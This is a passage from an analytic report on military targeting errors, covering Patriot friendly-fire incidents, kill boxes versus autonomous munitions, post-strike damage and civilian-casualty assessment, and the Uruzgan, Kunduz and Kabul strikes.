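- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
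- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the Patriots' positions and likely field of fire into account.

The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, those rules allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

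Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, SpaceNews reported. The Defense Science Board describes an incident in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). As in Zabul, several people agreed and were still wrong, perhaps because they were again relying on similar data.

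In the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, so two of the eleven objects they fired at in this count were friendly. A rule with a tiny error rate can still produce a high share of wrongful attacks when nearly everything in the area is friendly or civilian. The same would be true of a kill box over a road with thousands of cars and a few tanks.

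The board wanted operators to have more control. It accepted that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but thought it poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. In *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriots couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem back to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software.

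In the Tornado case, narrower criteria seem more likely to have helped than more human control. An operator with one minute to decide, no wider picture and a missile symbol on the screen has little basis for refusing to fire. More control would have helped only if the operator also had more time or better information.

Such losses still happen. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, and New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether a Patriot battery or a fighter was responsible. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. Central Command has not yet explained how the mistake happened.

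### Is a kill box like an autonomous weapon's search area?

*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists the Patriot and Harpy-type loitering munitions among several older weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. A Harpy-type munition circles over an area searching for something to attack. Suppose that instead of opening the kill box to crews, the land commander sends one over the valley from two until six, set to attack heavy transporters.

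Much of the preparation would be the same in both cases. The commander chooses the area, the hours and the kind of target before anyone knows which vehicles will come down the road. Friendly troops must know the boundaries and the hours. The commander also relies on a forecast, for example that few civilians drive through the valley at night. That forecast is less likely to be wrong for a smaller area and a shorter period.

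The comparison fails because a crew still judges each target in a kill box. The kill box removes the need for the land commander's approval, but the crew looks at the transporters and decides whether to strike. No crew makes that decision for the munition, so the description "heavy transporters" has to determine what it strikes. If a relief agency had hired the transporters to carry generators, a crew might notice civilians unloading them and hold its fire, even without a rule about generators. The munition could hold back only if its designers or operators had planned for such a case. A commander used to opening kill boxes therefore cannot assume that the same boundaries would make an autonomous weapon acceptable.

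However, the crew may exercise little judgment. At night and from high altitude, it might see only six warm rectangles on a road. The Patriot crew decided to fire, but it relied heavily on the computer's classification. A crew in a kill box with only one minute to accept or reject a target proposed by software would be in much the same position.

The choice of area can also make up for some of the missing human judgment. In open sea that all civilian ships have left, a weapon that attacks any large ship is much less likely to hit civilians than one searching the valley road. Even there, an enemy ship might surrender, and a human crew carrying out the attack could see that and stop it.

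Conditions can also change while the permission lasts. If families fleeing the fighting start driving down the valley at four, a crew can stop attacking and tell the land commander, who can close the box. The munition will keep searching until six unless somebody else sees the families and can still call it off.

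## Who judges what a strike did?

A crew leaving a kill box may report six burning transporters. In combat assessment, phase 6 of the targeting cycle, analysts estimate whether the brigade can still move its tanks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this phase into three tasks. In battle damage assessment, analysts estimate what the strike did to the target. In munitions effectiveness assessment, operations staff compare the weapons' performance with the weaponeers' predictions. Staff then use both results to recommend whether to strike again or move on.

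Suppose that aircraft return to the invented depot the night after the launcher strike and drop two bombs on the larger repair hall.

### The stages of damage assessment

| Stage | Question | Who answers it | When the report is due | Possible finding at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Did the weapon hit, and what did it break? | The unit that controlled the weapon, and intelligence units that can see the damage | One to two hours after the information arrives | Moderate damage to the hall, "probable" |
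| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job, and how long would repairs take? | The command's damage assessment cell, using all sources | Four to six hours after the information arrives | No engine changes for ten days |
| Target system | What has the enemy lost overall? | Analysts at the regional command or in national agencies | Daily | The brigade will run short of transporters within a week |

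The first two deadlines start when information arrives, not when the strike happens. If cloud hides the depot for two days, a report issued fifty hours after the bombing can still be on time.

The first report usually relies on a single source, such as the aircraft's video. Analysts label their confidence in the report "confirmed", "probable" or "possible". The report can be badly wrong, as officials' early claims about a 2021 drone strike in Kabul were. At the depot, the video might show a hole in the roof but not whether the crane beneath it still works. The enemy may also disguise or exaggerate the damage.

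To judge how much function the depot has lost, analysts need to know how it worked before the strike, for example how many transporters it repaired in a normal week. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want staff to decide beforehand what evidence would show success and which sensors could collect it. Intercepted signals are often the best evidence of lost function, but the depot's target folder warned that a strike would end intercepts of its radio.

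Ideally, the targeteer who developed the target helps to assess the damage. NATO goes further, with a Centralised Targeting Capacity in England that both produces target folders and assesses damage. People who have studied a depot for months can interpret the wreckage better than newcomers, but they are also less likely to ask whether it was still a depot. If a food charity had taken over the hall, assessors could report success on both physical and functional damage, and the only sign of the mistake might be that the brigade's transporters kept running.

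### Predictions in place of observations

Analysts often have no usable information about a target after a strike. They can leave the entry blank or, if the commander's guidance allows it, enter the predicted result until better information arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them to update the prediction at each step, for example when they learn that the bomb left the aircraft and headed for the right coordinates.

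Under the earlier assumptions, two bombs had an 81% chance of wrecking the crane. If the force bombed ten such workshops under cloud, its staff could report about eight wrecked cranes before anyone had seen one. Staff can reasonably use this prediction to plan the next day's missions, but it assumes that the coordinates and the target folder are correct, so it cannot reveal an error in either. The Joint Chiefs also warn that such estimates become less reliable further from the direct effects of the strike, so a prediction about the brigade is less certain than one about the crane.

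### Striking again and correcting the file

A report on functional damage or on the wider system can recommend another attack, and a commander decides whether to order it. If the crane survived because a bomb failed to explode, a second strike makes sense. If the crane is wrecked but the brigade has brought in a mobile one, bombing the hall again would achieve little. In that case, analysts should correct the folder, which lists the hall as critical, and planners should move the depot down the priority list or look for the mobile crane.

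Munitions effectiveness assessment can correct the weaponeers' figures in the same way, but one strike is weak evidence. If each attack has an 81% chance of success, about sixteen of twenty similar attacks should succeed. If only ten did, staff would have good reason to suspect the fuzes, the tactics or the assumed thickness of the roofs. Some of this work continues for years after a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider teams of engineers, tacticians and intelligence analysts on the ground the best way to do it, and want commanders to plan for them in advance because evidence soon disappears.

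### Who may report civilian harm?

A strike can destroy exactly what its planners wanted and still kill people they never meant to harm. In September 2015, the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two houses in Mosul. The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017) describes how Basim Razzo, who survived, recognised his own house and his brother's in an online video, one of hundreds the coalition had released as evidence of its precision. According to Airwars (2017), four members of the family died because the coalition had mistaken their home for an Islamic State headquarters. Damage analysts could have judged this attack a success on every point they normally check.

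Since 2019, American commanders have had to order a collateral damage assessment after a strike; before that it was optional. Analysts compare the harm with the estimate made before the strike. The assessment covers damage outside the target's boundary, so on a literal reading it would include patients in the clinic beside the depot but not aid workers inside the repair hall.

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest public study of how US forces looked into civilian deaths. Congress required the study, and the research institute RAND conducted it, using more than 80 interviews and unpublished military assessments. Reports of civilian deaths could come from inside the force, for instance from a pilot who saw a civilian in the rubble, or from residents, journalists, aid groups or social media posts.

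A "civilian casualty cell" at the command then checked whether US forces had struck that place at that time. If they had, the cell usually asked the responsible unit for its video and logs and prepared a credibility assessment. A report was credible if American or coalition action had "more likely than not" injured or killed civilians. Pentagon officials interpreted this as a probability of 51%. A commander could order a longer investigation into the causes.

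### Why video misses people under roofs

Aerial video of a collapsed building can't show bodies in the basement. In 19 of 21 cases from Afghanistan in 2010, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties that analysts had missed on aerial video, according to an earlier study that McNerney and colleagues cite. The result shows that video without visible casualties is weak evidence that a strike harmed no civilians. It is not an estimate of how often strikes in general kill unseen civilians, because the sample is small and investigators probably visited places where somebody already suspected harm.

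Suppose that witnesses' accounts make an analyst 60% sure that a strike on a house killed civilians, and the analyst then watches the video and sees no casualties. If video fails to show such deaths in 19 of 21 cases and never shows deaths that didn't happen, the probability falls to about 58%, and the report is still credible. If video failed to show only half of them, the probability would fall to 43%, and the cell should reject the report. The staff would therefore have to know how often video fails to show civilian deaths to reach the correct verdict.

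McNerney and colleagues found that, in practice, staff often rejected a report because no casualties were visible, especially after strikes on buildings. This effectively required positive proof, a higher standard than 51%. On 20 March 2017, US forces bombed a school near Raqqa, Syria, believing that 30 Islamic State fighters were using it. The first assessment found the reports of civilian deaths not credible. Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission then interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military reversed its finding after Human Rights Watch gave it the new evidence.

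Figures from a 2018 Joint Staff review suggest that the force would have missed many casualties without outside reports. Military sources helped identify all but 23 of 191 credible incidents in the war against Islamic State, yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the known casualties. If both figures cover the same incidents, those 23 had about ten times as many casualties on average as the others. The RAND team attributes this to military sensors being good at detecting a few people hit in the open or in a vehicle, but worse at detecting many people hit inside a building.

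### How far off were the official counts?

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, the journalists who told Razzo's story, tried to measure the gap directly. They visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). *Those who don't count and those who can't count*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes their account of the method. They collected the coordinates and date ranges of all 103 air strikes they could identify in three areas that Islamic State had held, and gave them to coalition analysts to check against military records. They found that one in five of the coalition strikes had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, as Democracy Now! (2017) reported.

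With a sample of about 100 strikes, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 13% to 28%. Even 13% would be about twenty times the official rate. A more serious limitation is that the three areas are not a random sample of Iraq. If they were more crowded than the places the coalition usually bombed, the survey would overstate the national rate, though probably not by enough to explain most of the difference from the official rate.

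*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) quotes a Central Command spokesman as saying that American and coalition forces "work very hard to be precise in airstrikes". That may well be true, but it doesn't address the finding about how many deaths the coalition failed to count. Airwars reported that the coalition had still not replied publicly three weeks after publication.

Official and outside counts also differed widely in 2019:

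| Country | Civilian deaths counted by the US military | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | 21 | 490 to 1,118 (Airwars) |
| Afghanistan | 108 | 559 (United Nations) |

Outside groups lack military strike records, so they may attribute another force's bomb to the United States. But the military's records had gaps too. Some units typed their strikes into a log by hand, and some members of the casualty cell could not open the network that held the official combat assessments. The cell may therefore find no matching strike even when there was one. McNerney, interviewed for *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022), called the Pentagon's estimates "far too low" and Airwars' procedures "very rigorous".

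Khan later led a New York Times series based on the Pentagon's own casualty files. In the commentary *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), members of the RAND team write that the series documented faulty intelligence and flawed procedures that repeatedly led to civilian deaths. They argue that the Pentagon was also failing to learn from those deaths.

RAND's companion review of the battle for Raqqa mainly blamed conditions on the ground and poor intelligence, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). It found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies and did not accuse coalition forces of violating the law of war, but it concluded that existing procedures did too little to prevent avoidable harm. The Pentagon largely accepted the criticism. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, acted on RAND's recommendations,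 DW reported, and in August 2022 his department released an action plan that CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, called an "unprecedented commitment".

### What a slow assessment costs

Suppose a force strikes 50 targets a day and 2% of the strikes, or one a day, share the same mistake, such as taking fuel tankers for missile launchers. If analysts discover the pattern in three days, the force makes the mistake about three times. If they take a month, it makes the mistake about thirty times, or sixty if the pace of strikes doubles. A force that speeds up the first five phases but not the sixth will therefore repeat more of its errors before anyone corrects them. This is why delays like the one in reviewing the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, can matter beyond the single case.

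Fast strikes are also harder to assess. A planned strike leaves a target folder, weaponeering calculations and a casualty estimate. In the war against Islamic State, the casualty cell struggled most to find video and damage assessments for strikes in self-defence, according to McNerney and colleagues. After one intense period in Iraq, ten people had to reconstruct three days of strikes to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building.

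The force may learn little even from a good investigation. People involved in an incident told the researchers that they usually never saw the findings. In 2009, senior leaders in Afghanistan ordered a study of several years' investigations, and the study team had to collect the reports from lawyers at each command. Between 2009 and 2012, periodic reviews of such reports identified recurring causes, commanders changed their tactics, and both the number and the rate of civilian casualties fell. Other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall, but this is the best evidence that phase 6 can make later strikes safer.

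When RAND finished its research in February 2021, the European and Indo-Pacific commands, which were preparing for a possible war with Russia or China, had no final procedures for assessing civilian casualties. Such a war could involve far more strikes in cities, with fewer independent groups able to visit the sites.

### Automated damage assessment

Software already supports parts of this work. Pilots and planners use one program daily to plan and debrief air combat missions. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists other tools that estimate the effects of lasers, microwave weapons, cyber attacks and electronic jamming, and says they also support battle damage assessment. These estimates are particularly useful when nobody can see the damage, but that is also when staff can most easily mistake a prediction for a result.

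Software that compares images from before and after a strike could shorten the first stage by finding a new hole in a roof as soon as the picture arrives. It would be no better than an analyst at seeing who was under the roof. If its developers trained it on past military findings, it could also learn the analysts' habit of treating a video that shows no people as proof that nobody died.

Automation might help civilians more by collecting reports from the ground. During the battle for Raqqa, intelligence analysts followed civilians' movements using Liveuamap, a service whose software gathers social media posts and other public information and maps them. A casualty cell could use similar software to match reports of deaths with the strike log within hours. Someone would still have to judge whether the reports were true, and the log would have to be complete.

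## What went wrong in the dynamic strikes at Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul?

US forces mistakenly killed civilians in three dynamic strikes in Afghanistan that military investigators later reconstructed. The strikes hit a convoy in Uruzgan province in 2010, a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and an aid worker's car in Kabul in 2021. In all three cases, someone on the US side had information before or during the attack that contradicted the decision to fire.

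### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

A US Special Forces team and Afghan soldiers were operating in the village of Khod when aircraft found three vehicles moving in the dark some miles away. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, but the team's commander, an Army captain, believed they were insurgents trying to outflank him. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) is the official summary of the investigation, which Major General Timothy McHale led.

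The captain could not see the vehicles. The crew of a Predator drone watched them from a base in Nevada, while video analysts known as screeners watched the same pictures in Florida and typed their observations into a chat window. The Predator pilot then passed information by radio to the controller beside the captain. The crew and screeners watched for three and a half hours according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), and for more than four according to the newspaper's later *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011).

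The table covers about an hour of it. The details come from *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that cites McHale's file page by page.

| Time | What happened | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.34 am | Screeners report a possible weapon in a pick-up | The pilot passes it on at once |
| 5.36 to 5.38 | Screeners report one child, then two | The crew disputes it, and the pilot tells the controller "two possible children" |
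| 5.41 | People in the pick-up seem to scuffle | The pilot reports possible human shields without asking the screeners |
| 5.45 | The controller says the team has opened an "AirTIC", a precautionary request for aircraft | By 6.01 the helicopter unit has logged a request to support troops in contact with the enemy |
| 6.17 | The passengers stop to pray | The crew takes this as a sign that they are Taliban |
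| Soon afterwards | Screeners report an adolescent | A crew member answers that "teenagers can fight" |

Judgment failed in the fix step, when the crew had to establish what the vehicles were. The pilot told McHale that the crew would call anything the screeners reported "possible" if the crew was unsure of it. The screeners had reported a possible weapon, but had stated as fact that children were present. When the pilot passed these reports on, both were "possible", so the captain heard them as equally doubtful.

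The crew also read ordinary behaviour as hostile. When the camera showed no weapons on the passengers, the pilot said that men hid them under their clothes so that nobody could identify them. The crew called a child who helped to load a vehicle "guilty".

The captain could approve the strike himself because he judged that the convoy was an imminent threat to his troops. A strike to kill a particular Taliban leader would have needed clearance from the regional air operations centre. The controller told McHale that the captain still thought at least one such leader was in the convoy, but the captain said he had discounted this. The stated reason for the strike therefore determined who could approve it, and self-defence left the decision with the captain, who had the least information about the vehicles.

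No one higher in the chain of command intervened. At the command post in Kandahar, where the drone's video was showing on a giant screen, the night duty officer had been in the post for three weeks. Three higher-ranking officers were asleep. The director of the operations centre later said that events had met his criteria for being woken, but the duty officer had thought it unnecessary to wake him. The mission log has no entry for two hours after 5.36. The duty officers at Kandahar and Bagram never contacted the military lawyers there.

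When the passengers stopped to pray, they were about four miles from the nearest coalition troops. The Los Angeles Times puts the convoy seven miles from the captain. The two distances may be measured from different points, but if they are comparable, the convoy was driving away from the troops it was supposedly about to attack. McHale found that the captain had no clear understanding of the vehicles' location or direction of travel.

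Two helicopters carried out the attack. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, their crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women were present. Commanders then took nearly 12 hours to report the evidence of civilian casualties. The official toll is "up to 23" dead and 12 injured, while the Los Angeles Times (2011) counted at least 15 dead.

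McHale blamed inaccurate reporting by the Predator crew and poorly functioning command posts. In *Compliance Trap*, an independent study, Holder (2022) is more sceptical of the rules themselves, and argues that the people involved worked to justify under those rules a strike they already wanted. Some of the recorded talk supports this. Early on, the controller said that they needed positive identification "to start dropping", as if identification were a hurdle on the way to an attack. A member of the Predator crew suggested waiting until the enemy opened fire, because any civilian casualties would then be the enemy's responsibility. But the captain held off for hours and asked for better information, so Holder's account fits the drone crew better than it fits him.

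### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

Five years later, an AC-130 gunship was supporting US Special Forces who were helping an Afghan force retake Kunduz from the Taliban. The crew was supposed to fire on a compound that insurgents controlled, but instead fired on a trauma hospital about 400 metres away, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders).

MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and staff had entered them properly in the no-strike database, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. But the crew did not have ready access to the database in the air and could not see any recognised medical symbol on the building at night.

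General John Campbell, then commander of US forces in Afghanistan, gave this account at a press conference on 25 November 2015. The gunship had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data, and its electronic communications failed on the way. The crew then moved to a wider orbit because it believed somebody had fired a missile at the aircraft, and the greater distance made its aim less accurate. When the crew entered the compound's coordinates, the sensors pointed to an empty field, so the crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the verbal description and found the hospital.

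Once the gunship was back in its original orbit, the same coordinates led to the right compound, but by then the crew trusted the description more than the coordinates. After an exchange involving the ground commander and the controller, the crew turned its weapons back to the building it had looked at first. Judgment failed at this step because nobody stopped to find out why the two parts of positive identification, function and location, disagreed.

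Campbell said that about a minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building it was about to attack, which were the hospital's. The headquarters had the no-strike list but missed this chance to catch the error, because it did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on the list.

The crew opened fire at about 2.08 am. MSF staff began calling American officials at about 2.19, but because there was fighting all around the city, it was unclear at first who was shooting at the hospital. Messages passed through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander on the ground understood what was happening. According to Central Command, he halted the strike at about 2.38, about 19 minutes after the first call.

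The investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised its count to 42, including 14 of its staff (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). Central Command says it has relied mainly on MSF for casualty figures.

Campbell concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He did not call this a war crime, and Central Command explains that the term is typically reserved for intentional acts. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that some interpretations of international law differ. The disagreement is largely about recklessness, and whether someone who fires without making sure of the target can be guilty of attacking what turns out to be there.

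### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport, where the United States was evacuating people. Commanders expected another attack within hours. In the 36 hours before the strike, they received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting, according to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie published by U.S. Central Command (2021). Many of the reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

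Up to six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. At 8.52 am a white Corolla stopped there, and drones followed it for the next eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for a California-based aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 pages of Central Command's first investigation, which are the main source for the analysts' interpretations.

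| What the cameras showed | What analysts concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a compound and somebody hands over a bag | The driver is working with ISIS-K | Ahmadi collects a laptop from his boss's home |
| The car takes an "erratic route" with many stops | He is avoiding street cameras | He is driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men load the boot carefully | They are handling explosives | They are loading water for his family |
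| The car enters a walled courtyard and someone shuts the gate | This is a staging place with an accomplice | He has come home |
| A large fireball follows the missile | The car was full of explosives | A propane tank behind the car has most likely caught fire |

The strike cell was in Qatar, and Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander in Afghanistan, approved the strike, according to Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The rule again allowed strikes in self-defence against an imminent threat, with a standard of "reasonable certainty". The missile hit at 4.53 pm, two minutes after the car backed into the courtyard. It killed three men and seven children. The youngest child was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*.

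McKenzie stressed that this was "not a rushed strike". A few minutes later he told reporters that his forces had had no time to develop a pattern of life, a record of what somebody normally does over days or weeks. Both statements can be true, because in eight hours the strike cell could see everything Ahmadi did that day but could not know that he did much the same on other days. Judgment failed when analysts inferred a hostile purpose from a routine they had never seen before.

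The conclusion depended heavily on how analysts interpreted what they saw, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. Suppose one in ten of the cars that stopped at the first compound belonged to the plot, and analysts then saw the driver of one car do three suspicious things. If each was five times as likely from an attacker as from an ordinary driver, and they were independent, the odds that the driver was an attacker would rise from 1:9 to 125:9, a probability of 93%. If each was only 1.2 times as likely, the probability would be 16%. Carrying boxes and dropping off passengers seem closer to the weaker kind of evidence, since many drivers in Kabul do both. Watching for longer helps only if analysts see something that an innocent driver would be unlikely to do.

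The strike cell had followed the wrong Corolla from the start, but the intelligence about the area had some value. The next day, somebody fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where Ahmadi had first stopped.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, carried out the second investigation. His report is classified, but the public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and reports no violation of law. Said called the strike cell's conclusion "not unreasonable", according to Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*. Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for the victims' families, answered that the personnel "saw what they wanted to see". Said's defence is fair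 to people who expected a bombing at any moment, but it is weaker as a defence of the procedure, which apparently gave nobody the job of asking what else the car's movements might mean.

The public statements after the strike were also wrong. Members of the strike team knew within about 20 minutes that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties, and within three hours analysts had assessed that three children were dead. Central Command said that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, although it was assessing the possibility. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* recounts that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous" three days later. The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its own investigation.

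### The three strikes compared

| | Uruzgan | Kunduz | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was watching | Predator crew, screeners in Florida, a command post, for a time a gunship crew | Gunship crew | Strike cell with up to six drones; separately, a CIA drone |
| Who held authority | An Army captain who could not see the vehicles | The Special Forces commander on the ground, through a controller | The ground commander in Afghanistan |
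| Basis for the strike | Imminent threat to troops | Support for an Afghan force; the US commander later found breaches of the rules | Imminent threat to the airport |
| Deaths | 15 to 23 | 30 (US investigation) to 42 (MSF) | 10 |
| Where judgment failed | Reading of behaviour and of reports of children | Matching a building to a location | Inferring a plot from one day's movements |
| Contrary information | Screeners' reports of children | The no-strike entry | The CIA drone's sighting of children; a report that the attack was delayed |
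| Discipline | Four reprimands, two admonishments | Administrative action, up to a general | None recommended |

### Was there too little time?

Time pressure explains little of what went wrong. The Americans watched the convoy in Uruzgan for more than three hours and the Corolla in Kabul for eight. One person investigators interviewed about the Kabul strike said new intelligence indicated that the airport attack had been delayed until the following day. The strike cell went ahead partly because it feared losing the car.

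Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the car had been in the courtyard for only two minutes when the missile hit, and that Said's review found evidence that children were there two minutes before launch. The strike cell reported only two adult men. Staff who went over the footage afterwards found a few partly hidden forms moving in the compound. A strike can therefore follow eight hours of surveillance and still leave almost no time to check who is near the target. The cell could have waited for the car to leave again, at the risk of having to stop it on a busy road.

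In Kunduz the crew needed time to check one thing, whether the building in its sights was on the no-strike list. Campbell said the crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital, so nothing there required it to fire at 2.08 rather than ten minutes later.

### Did people see what they expected?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that support existing beliefs. Investigators can easily overuse the term, because any mistaken belief looks biased in hindsight. A stricter test is whether the opposite observation would also have counted as evidence of guilt.

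The Predator crew took a possible rifle as a sign of hostility and the lack of visible rifles as a sign of concealment, so neither observation could make the passengers seem less hostile. The crew also first doubted that there were children present, then treated them as helpers or human shields. This reasoning about rifles was wrong because if seeing a weapon makes a convoy more likely to be hostile, seeing none must make it less likely. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 50% chance that a convoy is hostile and an even chance of seeing a weapon if it looks. If seeing one would raise the probability of hostility to 70%, seeing none must lower it to 30%, because the two equally likely results must average 50%.

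The Kabul analysts made a similar mistake with the car's route. If a direct drive to the airport would have looked threatening and a winding one looked evasive, the route was not evidence either way. They also first concluded that the car had come from an ISIS-K compound, drew several other conclusions from that one, and then treated those as independent support for it.

The bias at Kunduz was narrower. The crew kept to its first choice of building when the coordinates did not match it, but had no fixed idea about the people in the hospital.

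The same pattern appeared before the Kabul strike and outside Afghanistan. The Pentagon casualty files that The New York Times obtained cover more than 1,300 reports from the Middle East since 2014. In one case from Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which was actually a child, into an Islamic State position and struck the building.

### Would better communication have been enough?

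The Kunduz strike could probably have been prevented, because all the information needed was already in a military database. After 2.19, a direct line from MSF to the gunship could have ended the attack much sooner.

Communication failed differently at Uruzgan, where messages arrived but changed on the way. "Children" became "possible children", and a precautionary request for aircraft became what McHale called a "911 call", so the helicopter crews took off believing that troops were already under fire. If the captain had been able to read the screeners' chat, he would have known that they had reported two children without the word "possible". That might have stopped him, although the crew's talk of human shields suggests that some people involved were prepared to accept a strike on a convoy with children in it.

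Better communication links would have helped least in the Kabul strike, because the strike cell already had live video from several aircraft and dozens of intelligence reports but misread them. The exception was a sighting by the operators of a CIA drone, who saw children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. A warning at that point might have come too late, and Khan reports that the military's documents don't mention the sighting.

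### Were earlier checks missing?

None of these targets went through the agency vetting and board discussion that the invented depot received. Agencies vetting Ahmadi's car might have asked whether anybody had independent evidence about the driver, and the CIA would normally have had a vote. But commanders expected a bombing that day, so even an urgent vote would have been too slow. They could have required in advance that someone outside the strike cell argue for the innocent explanation, which takes minutes.

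Work done before a strike does not protect anyone if it fails to reach the crew. At Kunduz, staff had handled the hospital's coordinates correctly, and months of preparation would not have improved them, but the gunship took off without them. Longer procedures do not rule out mistakes in planned attacks either, as the strike on the school at Minab shows.

Confirmation bias best explains the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, and a failure to deliver existing data best explains Kunduz. Self-defence rules made the confirmation bias worse by leaving the decision to strike with people who already believed they were facing an attack.

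### What could software have caught?

Kunduz is the clearest case where software could have helped, and it would not have needed artificial intelligence. A program could compare a weapon's aimpoint with every entry on the no-strike list and raise an alarm if any were within, say, 100 metres. It would have to use the aircraft's actual aimpoint, because the coordinates the controller had supplied were for the correct compound, 400 metres away, and would have raised no alarm. The same program, run at Bagram, could have matched the hospital's coordinates to the list in the minute before the crew fired, even with the gunship's own electronics down. But alarms would be frequent in a city full of clinics, schools and mosques, and crews might learn to dismiss them.

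At Uruzgan, software could have shown the captain the screeners' original words and kept the count of children on his screen. It could have plotted the convoy's distance from his troops and flagged any increase. It could also have woken a senior officer once events met the criteria.

In Kabul, a program that searched every frame for people might have marked the half-hidden figures in the courtyard, but somebody would have had to notice the mark and call off the strike within about two minutes. Software with a good map of aid offices might have recognised one of Ahmadi's stops, his employer's office, as an aid office, which could have prompted someone to raise the question that nobody asked at the time.

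The same software could have repeated the main error faster. The intelligence described a white Corolla, and a search program would have found one at the suspect compound. If its developers had trained it on earlier analysts' labels, it might have learned that careful loading, winding routes and groups of adult men indicate a threat. The Ramadi case would have gone into its training data as a fighter with a heavy object, unless someone had corrected the file. A threat score of 90% would have looked like independent confirmation, although it would mostly have repeated the analysts' original judgment.

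### Reforms and their reduction

After Uruzgan, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of forces in Afghanistan, ordered more demanding training scenarios, case studies of past incidents and standard terminology for stressful operations. He also asked the Air Force for guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft. After Kunduz, commanders suspended, reprimanded or retrained personnel and sent five people out of Afghanistan, but brought no criminal charges. Despite these measures, the analysts in the Kabul strike misread men with bags much as the Predator crew had at Uruzgan eleven years earlier.

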